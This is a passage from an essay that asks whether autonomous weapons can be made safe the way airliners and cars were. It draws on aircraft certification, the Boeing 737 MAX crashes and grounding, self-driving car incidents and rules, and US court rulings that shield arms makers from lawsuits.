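Armies can measure the percentage of the machine's targeting errors that operators catch by inserting false targets into exercises without warning the operators. They can raise it by giving operators a separate source of information, enough time, and permission to refuse. Human approval is therefore a strong safeguard when the attack is slow and the operator can see the target independently, but a weak one when the operator has ten seconds and only the machine's label to go on.

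## How did aviation and cars become safer without being banned?

Governments have generally allowed airliners and cars, but they often ban particular models. An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design, and the regulator can ground that type after an accident. American carmakers can sell a new model without a safety regulator's approval, but the government can later order them to repair it. These powers give manufacturers a strong reason to test their products and fix known faults.

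### The fall in airline accidents

Early jet travel was dangerous. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Werfelman) cites Boeing data showing more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, or about 0.2 per million. The two counts include different aircraft, but that cannot explain so large a difference.

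Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology prefers to measure a passenger's chance of dying on a flight. MIT News' *Study* gives these worldwide figures:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

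Flying became about 39 times safer in half a century. Barnett suggests several causes, including collision-avoidance equipment, training and the work of regulators and investigators, but the figures do not show how much each contributed. Design approval cannot be the whole explanation. Between 2018 and 2022, the death rate in the countries with the worst records was 36.5 times the rate in those with the best, although airlines in both groups fly many of the same aircraft types. Maintenance, training and supervision probably account for much of the gap.

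Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent between the last two decades. It counts 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025 but leaves out Air India Flight 171, which killed 260 people in June 2025, because the international group that classifies accidents had not assigned it a category. Including the crash would barely change the accident rate but would multiply the deaths recorded for 2025.

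### How regulators approve an aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner in stages. It certifies the design, approves the factory, and then requires an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. The manufacturer has to supply the evidence at every stage.

For the aircraft's systems, engineers list every way that a function could fail and rate how bad the result would be. The worse the result, the less likely the failure has to be. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the scale:

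| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or a few people killed or badly hurt | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

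The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the Concorde programme. British regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophe caused by the aircraft's systems in 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

The limit applies to each type of failure, so the whole aircraft is allowed more risk than that. The world's jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. At one in a billion per flight hour, a single type of failure would cause a catastrophe in that fleet about once every 13 years. If every aircraft had 100 such types of failure, all at the limit, there would be about eight catastrophes a year. Boeing counted an average of about three fatal accidents a year from all causes, so real systems do considerably better than the limit. The FAA also warns that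 the figures are not targets for the accident rate.

A separate rule, at least as important, is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be. There are narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or that matter only in extremely rare conditions. Engineers therefore need backups, and must look for events that could disable both the main system and its backup, such as a fire, a burst tyre or the same maintenance mistake made on both.

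#### Software standards

Butler and Finelli calculated in 1993 that nobody can test software long enough to show a failure rate of one in a billion. The FAA accepts this and notes that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because engineers cannot list all the states the system can be in. It therefore looks at how carefully the manufacturer developed the software.

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178, which an industry body first published in 1982. It divides software into five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have. For the most critical level, the current version has 71 objectives, many of which must be checked by people who did not write the code. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and all the code back to a requirement.

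Engineers must also test each condition that affects a decision. Suppose a program acts only if three conditions are all true. Engineers need one test in which all three are true, and three more in which only one is false, a different one each time, to show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes four tests instead of the eight needed to try every combination. A decision with 20 conditions can take as few as 21 tests instead of more than a million.

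This process finds code that does not meet the requirements. It is much less effective at finding requirements that are wrong, because software can meet its requirements and pass its tests but still be unsafe to use on an aircraft.

### Learning from accidents without assigning blame

After an accident, an independent body investigates. Under international civil aviation rules, the investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". Courts and prosecutors may still act in separate proceedings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, and lawyers may not use its formal conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages.

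The NTSB's independence from the FAA is important because the FAA may have contributed to the accident by approving a bad design. The NTSB makes public recommendations, and the FAA decides whether to follow them. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires every operator of that aircraft type to inspect the aircraft, repair it or stop flying it. One airline's crash can therefore lead to repairs on aircraft belonging to hundreds of others.

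Waiting for crashes is a deadly way to find faults. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after the crew misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The FAA responded by paying for a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally does not punish someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Having NASA run the system helped persuade pilots that the FAA would not see who had filed a report.

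Certification deals with failures that engineers can predict, while reports and investigations find some of those they missed. Because the reports are voluntary, they can reveal a hazard but not show how common it is. A rise in their number may mean that flying has become more dangerous or only that more people trust the reporting system.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these arrangements were in place when two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months and killed 346 people. The fullest account, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), strongly criticises Boeing and the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

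#### The design fault

To compete with a new version of the Airbus A320, Boeing updated the 737, a 1960s design. The new 737 MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it handle differently in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without any action from the pilots.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to lower the nose. When the pilots corrected this with a switch, MCAS did it again five seconds after they let go. After several rounds, the pilots could no longer raise the nose by pulling on the controls.

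In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In March 2016 its managers approved a more powerful version, and within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the more powerful version. Most pilots therefore did not know that the software existed.

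#### Delegated certification

The FAA does not have enough staff to check everything, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees do part of the checking for it. The committee found four cases in which such employees at Boeing failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013, for example, one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure".

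Boeing's deeper error was to underrate the severity of an MCAS malfunction. It did not treat the system as critical to safety because it assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and deal with it. The severity rating determines how much checking a system gets, so this mistake weakened every later step. If Boeing had rated the malfunction as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have forbidden a design that relied on one sensor.

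Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee replied that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the regulations were at fault. Some of the conduct the committee criticised broke no rule, which supports its view.

#### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia lost control of the nose of their MAX after a mechanic had fitted a badly calibrated sensor. A third pilot riding in the flight deck realised what was happening and told them to cut the power to the stabiliser motor. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the runaway stabiliser or the switches that stopped it.

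The next day another crew flew the same aircraft, as Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A fuller log entry might have saved them, although it would not have corrected the design.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and told Boeing to change the software. It did not ground the MAX, relying on pilots to manage the fault in the meantime. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

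On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and all 157 people aboard died. China, the European Union, Canada and others banned the MAX from flying before the FAA grounded it on 13 March. The FAA said that by then satellite data and wreckage suggested a link between the crashes.

#### The grounding and return

The American grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months. FAA (2020) lists seven problems that Boeing or its suppliers had to correct. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if one appears to be wrong. Each time the nose is too high, it acts once instead of repeatedly, and it always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose. A new monitor detects and stops faulty commands to the stabiliser. The warning that the sensors disagree, which had worked only for airlines that bought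 an optional display, now works on every 737 MAX.

The FAA also adopted the principle that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The earlier safety argument had relied on the crew responding quickly.

More than 40 FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review. Experts who had not worked on the original certification, including some from NASA and the US Air Force, also reviewed the changes, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* reports that the FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, on condition that airlines made the corrections and trained their pilots, including in flight simulators.

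EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, made its own assessment instead of simply accepting the American decision. It started with MCAS but soon extended the work to the whole flight control system and how pilots interact with it. It allowed the MAX to return to service in January 2021. This second assessment was valuable because the FAA was judging a system it had already approved.

The Boeing 737 MAX is strong evidence that certification can fail badly when the manufacturer misjudges a risk and the regulator lacks the information to notice. The ban on flying the plane forced Boeing to redesign the system that had passed certification, and no one else could die from the same fault in the meantime. Regulators should have imposed the ban after the first crash, but they waited until the second.

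#### Restrictions since 2020

In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft for inspection and capped production. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that the FAA raised the cap from 38 to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, after inspecting the production lines.

In 2019 the FAA had also taken away Boeing's power to issue final airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Inspectors found similar quality whether Boeing or the FAA was responsible, so the FAA returned the power in full from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The alternating weeks were a small test of whether a company could be trusted to check itself, although Boeing knew that the FAA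 was comparing the results.

Airlines could not put two more versions of the MAX into service until the FAA certified them in 2026. It certified the smallest in August, after a programme that began in 2018 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*), and the largest in October (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*).

### Machine learning in aircraft

Software that learns from examples does not fit DO-178 well. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement behind it, but not one of the millions of numbers in a neural network. Testing every line of the code that runs the network also shows little, because the same few lines produce both right and wrong answers.

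Regulators have responded by starting with the easiest cases. In a 2024 plan, the FAA separated systems that engineers train and then freeze from systems that keep learning in service. A frozen system behaves the same way after testing as it did during the test, so the test results stay valid. The FAA intends to gain experience with lower-risk uses before it considers critical ones.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into those that only assist the pilot, those that share tasks with the pilot, and the most advanced, which act on their own. In its 2024 guidance, which covers the first two groups, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and measure how well the system handles data it has not seen. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal rules on the trustworthiness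 of AI.

At the start of 2026, neither agency had finished a general standard for using machine learning where a failure could be catastrophic. Neither has banned machine learning from aircraft, but manufacturers must show that a system is safe before putting it into service. For the most critical uses, there has been no accepted way to show this, and the effect has been much the same as a moratorium.

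### How cars became safer

American car safety law dates from 1966, a year after the lawyer Ralph Nader criticised carmakers in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now sets these standards. Manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet them, and NHTSA buys some cars and tests them.

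If a car fails to meet a safety standard or has a defect that endangers people, the manufacturer must tell the owners and repair it free of charge. Manufacturers start most recalls, but NHTSA can order one. Owners can usually keep driving a recalled car, but dealers must repair a new one before selling it.

In Europe, a national authority has to approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software to cheat on emissions tests, the European Union strengthened the system. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to order recalls itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Volkswagen's cars had passed approval, so regulators still need to check products after they go on sale.

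American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.2 in 2024. In 2015 NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Seat belts work only when people wear them, so laws and campaigns aimed at drivers deserve some of the credit.

The 1966 law cannot explain the whole decline. Before then, the death rate had already been falling by about 3 per cent a year, from about 24 per 100 million miles in 1921. Since 1966 it has fallen slightly more slowly. Better roads and medical care helped in both periods. The law may still have prevented many deaths, because nobody knows whether the earlier decline would have continued without it.

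### Self-driving cars

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states decide who may drive them. A self-driving car falls under both systems, because its software does work that used to require a licensed driver. States such as California therefore issue permits for automated driving and can revoke them.

#### Uber, 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time it discarded its record of her previous movements and predicted a new path. It could not classify someone outside a crossing as a pedestrian.

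Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had programmed that software to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The company relied on the operator to intervene, but the operator was watching a video on a phone. The NTSB blamed the operator's inattention for the crash but also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak supervision. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and the company never resumed them there.

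#### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Stopping at the roadside is the standard safe state for a car, but here it caused further harm because the software had not detected the person underneath. Engineers have to check that a safe state is still safe after the kind of failure that triggers it.

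California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, and later admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. It had not regained the permits when General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. The concealment did at least as much damage to the company as the software fault, which gives companies some reason not to hide accidents.

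#### Rules for automated driving

Since June 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Before the order, nobody had a national count of such crashes. NHTSA relaxed some of the reporting requirements in 2025. The reports are hard to compare across companies because some companies' cars record far more about a crash than others do, and the order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive.

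If NHTSA grants an exemption, federal rules let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 cars a year that do not meet the normal standards, such as cars with no steering wheel. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that House members took up in early 2026, proposed to raise that limit to 90,000. It also proposed that developers prepare a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

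Britain chose to require approval for self-driving cars before they are used on the road. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than the average driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information is a crime. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, as in aviation. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

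A United Nations forum writes vehicle rules that many countries, though not the United States, use when approving vehicles. In 2020 it agreed on rules for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. At first these cars could drive themselves only at up to 60 kilometres per hour, and only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. In 2022 the forum raised the speed limit to 130. It had set a target of June 2026 for broader rules, under which manufacturers would have to support a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring after sale.

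#### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has the largest published record of driving without a person at the wheel. Its figures cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities, and about 80 per cent fewer that caused any injury.

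Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must give NHTSA. It estimates the human rate from police records, adjusts it for the many minor crashes that people never report, and weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The adjustment for unreported crashes is uncertain, but serious injuries rarely go unreported, so that uncertainty hardly affects the larger of the two reductions.

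Waymo and the insurance company Swiss Re also compared liability claims, which do not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers. Two methods with different weaknesses gave similar results, although Waymo took part in both studies.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show how often they kill people. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in only about 1.5 deaths over 127 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. The RAND Corporation's calculation leads to the same conclusion. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car.

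A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had passed school buses that were stopped to let children on or off. School officials in Austin reported that this had continued after an earlier update. A software recall can reach every car within days, but someone still has to check that the new version works.

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do in cities where they operate. The company introduced the cars gradually, keeping trained people at the wheel for years before removing them and operating only where its permits allowed.

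### Temporary prohibition as a tool

Transport regulators have not had to choose between banning machines and improving them, because they use bans to force improvements. These are some of the prohibitions they have imposed:

| Prohibition | Example | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| No service before approval | Two new versions of the 737 MAX | The FAA certified them in August and October 2026 |
| Grounding | All 737 MAX aircraft, from March 2019 | The FAA lifted it after 20 months, once Boeing had redesigned MCAS |
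| Limit on production | 38 MAX aircraft a month | The FAA raised it to 42 in October 2025 |
| Loss of delegated powers | Boeing's right to certify each finished MAX, from 2019 | The FAA restored it fully in July 2026 |
| Ban on an operator | Lion Air's flights to the European Union, from 2007 | The EU lifted it in 2016 |
| Suspended permit | Cruise's driverless cars in California, from October 2023 | It had not ended when General Motors stopped funding the service |

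Each of these applied to a particular product or company, and most ended once the company showed it had fixed the problem. Regulators could therefore ground an unsafe aircraft without proving that it could never be made safe. The company had to produce the evidence, and it lost money until it did.

Deciding when to ground an aircraft is the hardest part. Grounding a type after every crash would often ground safe aircraft, but waiting for proof may lead to more deaths. The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash in 2018. It acted faster after a UPS MD-11 cargo jet lost an engine on take-off in Louisville on 4 November 2025 and crashed, killing 14 people by Boeing's count. The FAA grounded the MD-11 within four days, before investigators had established the cause. That decision was easier because the MD-11 was an old aircraft that carried only cargo, and few companies still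 flew it. Grounding the MAX in 2018 would have disrupted airlines around the world and hurt the country's largest aircraft manufacturer, but it would have saved the 157 people on Flight 302.

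## Does the comparison with transport hold for weapons?

Early aircraft and cars killed many people, but hardly any government banned them. Investigators found out why, engineers corrected the causes, and both machines became many times safer. If governments had banned jet airliners in 1959, nobody would have gained the experience that made fatal crashes rare. Opponents of banning autonomous weapons can argue that a ban would be the same mistake. Early models will fail, but engineers who study the failures may eventually build weapons that make fewer errors than soldiers.

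The comparison holds for the engineering, since a cracked part or a software error is much the same problem in a missile as in an airliner. But transport also became safer because crash investigators, regulators, courts and customers put pressure on engineers, and much of that pressure is missing for weapons.

### Enemies who study the faults

Self-driving cars must handle hazards such as a child running into the road, but hardly anyone is trying to make them hit her. *Autonomous AI in War*, an essay by the engineer Robert Marks in Mind Matters, points out that an intelligent enemy will look for a situation the weapon's designers did not consider. The designers then develop a countermeasure, the enemy looks for a way around it, and the cycle repeats. Marks adds that there are few wars in which to test a weapon, whereas a car can be tested on plenty of roads.

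Boeing's correction to the software behind the two 737 MAX crashes kept working, but a weapon's protection against a decoy lasts only until the enemy builds a better decoy. An army's failure rate may therefore not fall steadily with experience the way the airlines' did.

Disclosing faults is also riskier for weapons than for aircraft. The FAA publicly warns every operator of an aircraft type about an unsafe condition. If an army did the same for a faulty drone, the enemy could exploit the fault until the army had repaired every drone.

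However, an enemy usually wants a weapon to miss. A decoy that draws a missile to a plywood tank makes the weapon fail, but it causes an accident only if somebody is nearby. False satellite signals are more dangerous to civilians, because they can send a weapon somewhere its users never chose. But many accidents, including the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns, involved no known enemy trick. Armies can correct confusing displays, firing modes and faulty identification equipment much as airlines would. Marks, who opposes a ban, concludes that countries should keep developing these weapons to counter their enemies' weapons.

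### Telling an error from a lawful attack

An airliner crash is itself evidence that something went wrong, but destruction by a weapon is not, because weapons are supposed to destroy things. Human Rights Watch (2015) explains that this makes a defect harder to infer in court. If a car's brakes fail, a judge may infer a defect without knowing exactly what it was, because sound brakes do not fail. If an autonomous weapon kills a civilian, it may have malfunctioned, or its designers may have failed to provide for the situation, but there may also be no defect, since the law of war permits some incidental deaths in an attack on a military target.

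The same difficulty makes faults hard to detect statistically. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks and expects 50 of them to kill civilians lawfully. A new software fault adds five attacks that kill civilians wrongfully. Chance would typically move the total up or down by about seven, so counting these attacks would not reveal the fault. An aviation regulator who expected no crashes and saw five would notice the problem at once.

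Better records would solve part of this problem. An army could log what each weapon was allowed to attack and what it hit, and investigate every mismatch, whether or not anyone died. The Gettysburg's crew meant to shoot down a cruise missile and hit a Super Hornet, which is a mismatch under any interpretation of the law. Logs would help less when people disagree about whether a man in a field was a fighter, because the log would record only how the weapon classified him.

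Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, also sees a moral difference. In an interview with Davey (2016), in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, he argues that intending harm "carries a special legal and moral burden". That is a reason to demand more evidence for a weapon than for a car, but it does not show that engineers cannot supply that evidence.

### Who bears the risk

Airline passengers choose to fly, benefit from the journey and can complain to politicians who want their votes. Civilians endangered by weapons are more like pedestrians, such as Elaine Herzberg, who gained nothing from the Uber test car that killed her in 2018. But Arizona's governor answered to voters who crossed the same roads, and he soon suspended the tests. The families of the children killed at Minab in 2026 had no vote in the country that fired the missiles.

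Foreign civilians can benefit from autonomous weapons. People in a besieged city may owe their lives to an automatic gun that shoots down rockets. Civilians near a target would also gain if an accurate autonomous weapon replaced artillery. Writing in Technology and Society, Missy Cummings imagines a weapon that detects a child in the last seconds of an attack and diverts itself to a less harmful spot. But these civilians are not the weapon's customers, so they cannot insist on that feature when an army has to choose between it and a longer range.

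Armies have strong reasons to protect their own people. If a flaw causes a weapon to shoot down friendly pilots, the pilots' colleagues will sit on the inquiry, and the pilots' families will live in the country that bought the weapon. The comparison with transport should therefore hold better for friendly fire than for attacks on foreign civilians.

### Scarce and secret data

Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, but Patriot batteries made only 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq campaign. Even if all 11 had been correct, we could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate was below about 24 per cent.

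Armies also keep much of their information secret. After an American missile killed six US Marines in 1991, the Pentagon refused to disclose classified information about the missile's capabilities, the tactics of the aircraft that fired it and the orders in force. Even peacetime records can be hard to use. According to Defense Daily's *GAO*, an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office found that the armed services recorded aviation accidents to different standards and did not track all the relevant data, which made it hard for the Pentagon to analyse trends.

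The main problem with secrecy is that outsiders cannot check an army's conclusions about its weapons. Researchers can check Waymo's safety claims against crash reports and insurance records, but people outside an army have no such records for checking a drone's error rate. The army itself can still learn from malfunctions, because investigators with security clearance can read the classified records, and an autonomous weapon may record more than a soldier would remember.

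### No regulator above the state

Boeing had to stop delivering the 737 MAX when the FAA grounded it. A defence ministry, by contrast, buys its weapons, decides whether they are safe enough and usually investigates what goes wrong. In the 1990s, GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* reported that earlier studies, including some by the Air Force itself, had questioned the independence of accident investigators because of their ties to the command that had the accident. Until shortly before that report, only the Army required its investigation boards to include voting members from its safety centre.

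Supporters of the comparison can answer that the FAA and the NTSB, which investigates crashes, belong to the same government too. The important separation is between these agencies and Boeing, and a state can make a similar one inside its armed forces. In the US Navy's submarine safety programme, for example, the engineers who set the standards do not report to the managers responsible for cost.

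Foreign states, however, cannot easily act as a check on the safety of weapons as they do with airliners. China and the European Union banned the 737 MAX from flying before the FAA grounded it, but no foreign authority can ground another country's drones. Allies can refuse to buy a weapon or to let it fly from their territory, but they are unlikely to know about its faults unless the owner tells them.

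### Lawsuits against arms makers

Carmakers that sell a defective car may have to pay the people it injures. Asaro mentions that Volvo intended to accept full responsibility for accidents its self-driving cars caused, and argues that this kind of liability encourages manufacturers to make their products as safe as possible. But he says that a wrongly targeted victim in war has "no real legal recourse".

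That is close to the truth in the United States, where courts have protected arms makers in two ways.

#### The government contractor defence

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia during a training exercise but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, claiming among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

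The Supreme Court accepted the government contractor defence by five votes to four. Under this defence, an arms maker is not liable for a dangerous design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers that only the maker knew about.

The majority reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that the law already protects the government from lawsuits over such choices. If juries could hold the manufacturer liable instead, it would raise its prices and the government would pay anyway. The defence would not normally cover a stock helicopter that the government ordered by model number, because no official had considered the hatch.

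Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that an official might approve a plan without understanding it, and that the defence would cover even an obvious, easily corrected defect if the manufacturer had overlooked it. This objection matters more for machine learning than it did for a hatch. The duty to warn covers only dangers the maker knows about, so it gives the maker no reason to search a neural network for hidden faults, and an army that wants such a search has to require it in the contract.

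#### Claims that arise from combat

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence in many situations, but not over the armed forces' combatant activities in wartime. According to Human Rights Watch, the act also excludes claims over policy choices, such as the selection of a weapon's design, and claims that arise in a foreign country. Britain's highest court has allowed soldiers' families to sue their government, but not over high-level policy or decisions in the heat of battle.

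American judges extended the combat exception to manufacturers. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the companies that helped build Aegis, the Vincennes's missile and radar system, claiming its design was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case. It held that neither the United States nor its contractors owed a duty of reasonable care to the people American forces directed their fire at. The judges saw little sense in compensating a few victims of negligence when war deliberately harms so many innocent people. In *Nejad v. United States*, an earlier suit over the same flight, a court had reasoned that judges lack standards for deciding whether forces took reasonable care in combat.

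The families of the six Marines also lost their lawsuit. A Maverick missile from an American aircraft had hit the Marines' armoured vehicle as they rode towards Iraqi forces. The families alleged that the missile strayed from its target because the manufacturer, Hughes, had built it badly. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), a federal district court in California dismissed the suit before the families could gather evidence. The judge held that they could not prove the cause without revealing the missile's secret design. The judge also thought that in war the benefits of quick production far outweigh the risks of defective workmanship, and that lawsuits would make manufacturers "act too cautiously".

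This reasoning is almost the opposite of the reasoning behind car safety law. It is easier to defend for ammunition that soldiers need tomorrow than for software that will control thousands of weapons for years.

#### The 2026 ruling

On 22 April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed military contractors' protection from lawsuits. An employee of a Fluor subcontractor had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan, and the Army had found that Fluor failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required. The justices voted six to three to let an injured soldier's suit go ahead. They held that a link to combat does not by itself protect a contractor. A contractor is protected only if the government ordered or authorised the disputed conduct, or if the conduct can fairly count as the military's own decision.

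Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that contractors would defend themselves by blaming the armed forces, which could expose secret documents and force commanders to testify. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that the ruling overturned tests other appeals courts had used, and that Congress could restore the wider protection. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider their risks and prices.

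The ruling's reasoning could help soldiers like those in the Maverick case, although the ruling was not about weapons. If a factory departs from the approved specifications, the government has not ordered the defect. *Boyle* would still cover a fault in software that the government approved in detail. The position of foreign civilians is less certain, because the justices did not say whether a manufacturer owes a duty of care to people its customer fires at.

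Human Rights Watch's account of contractors' immunity predates this ruling and is now too sweeping, but the practical obstacles it describes remain. A family abroad would need money, an American lawyer and technical experts, and the government could still declare the evidence secret. Courts have also tended to limit manufacturing-defect claims to physical products, so such claims are a poor fit for software.

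Ending manufacturers' immunity, as Cummings proposes, would give them a reason to look for faults that nobody has specified. It would probably help soldiers and allied pilots more than foreign civilians, who would still face the other obstacles. The judge in the Maverick case thought lawsuits unnecessary because the government can cancel contracts or prosecute. A government has great power over a company that sells missiles to hardly anyone else, but it might not use that power for people outside its borders.

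### The armed forces' own safety record

The best military evidence for the comparison comes from aircraft. The US Air Force's most serious accidents, called Class A mishaps, are those that involve a death, a permanent total disability, the loss of an aircraft or costly damage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Plague of Accidents* (2004) gives the Class A rate from 1947 to 2003, and two later articles, *Toward Zero Mishaps* and *Rising Safety*, give the figures for 2006 and 2014.

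| Year | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flying hours |
|---|---|
| 1947 | 44.22 |
| 1959 | Below 10 for the first time |
| 1983 | Below 2 for the first time |
| 2003 | 1.39 |
| 2006 | 0.90 |
| 2014 | 0.44 (preliminary) |

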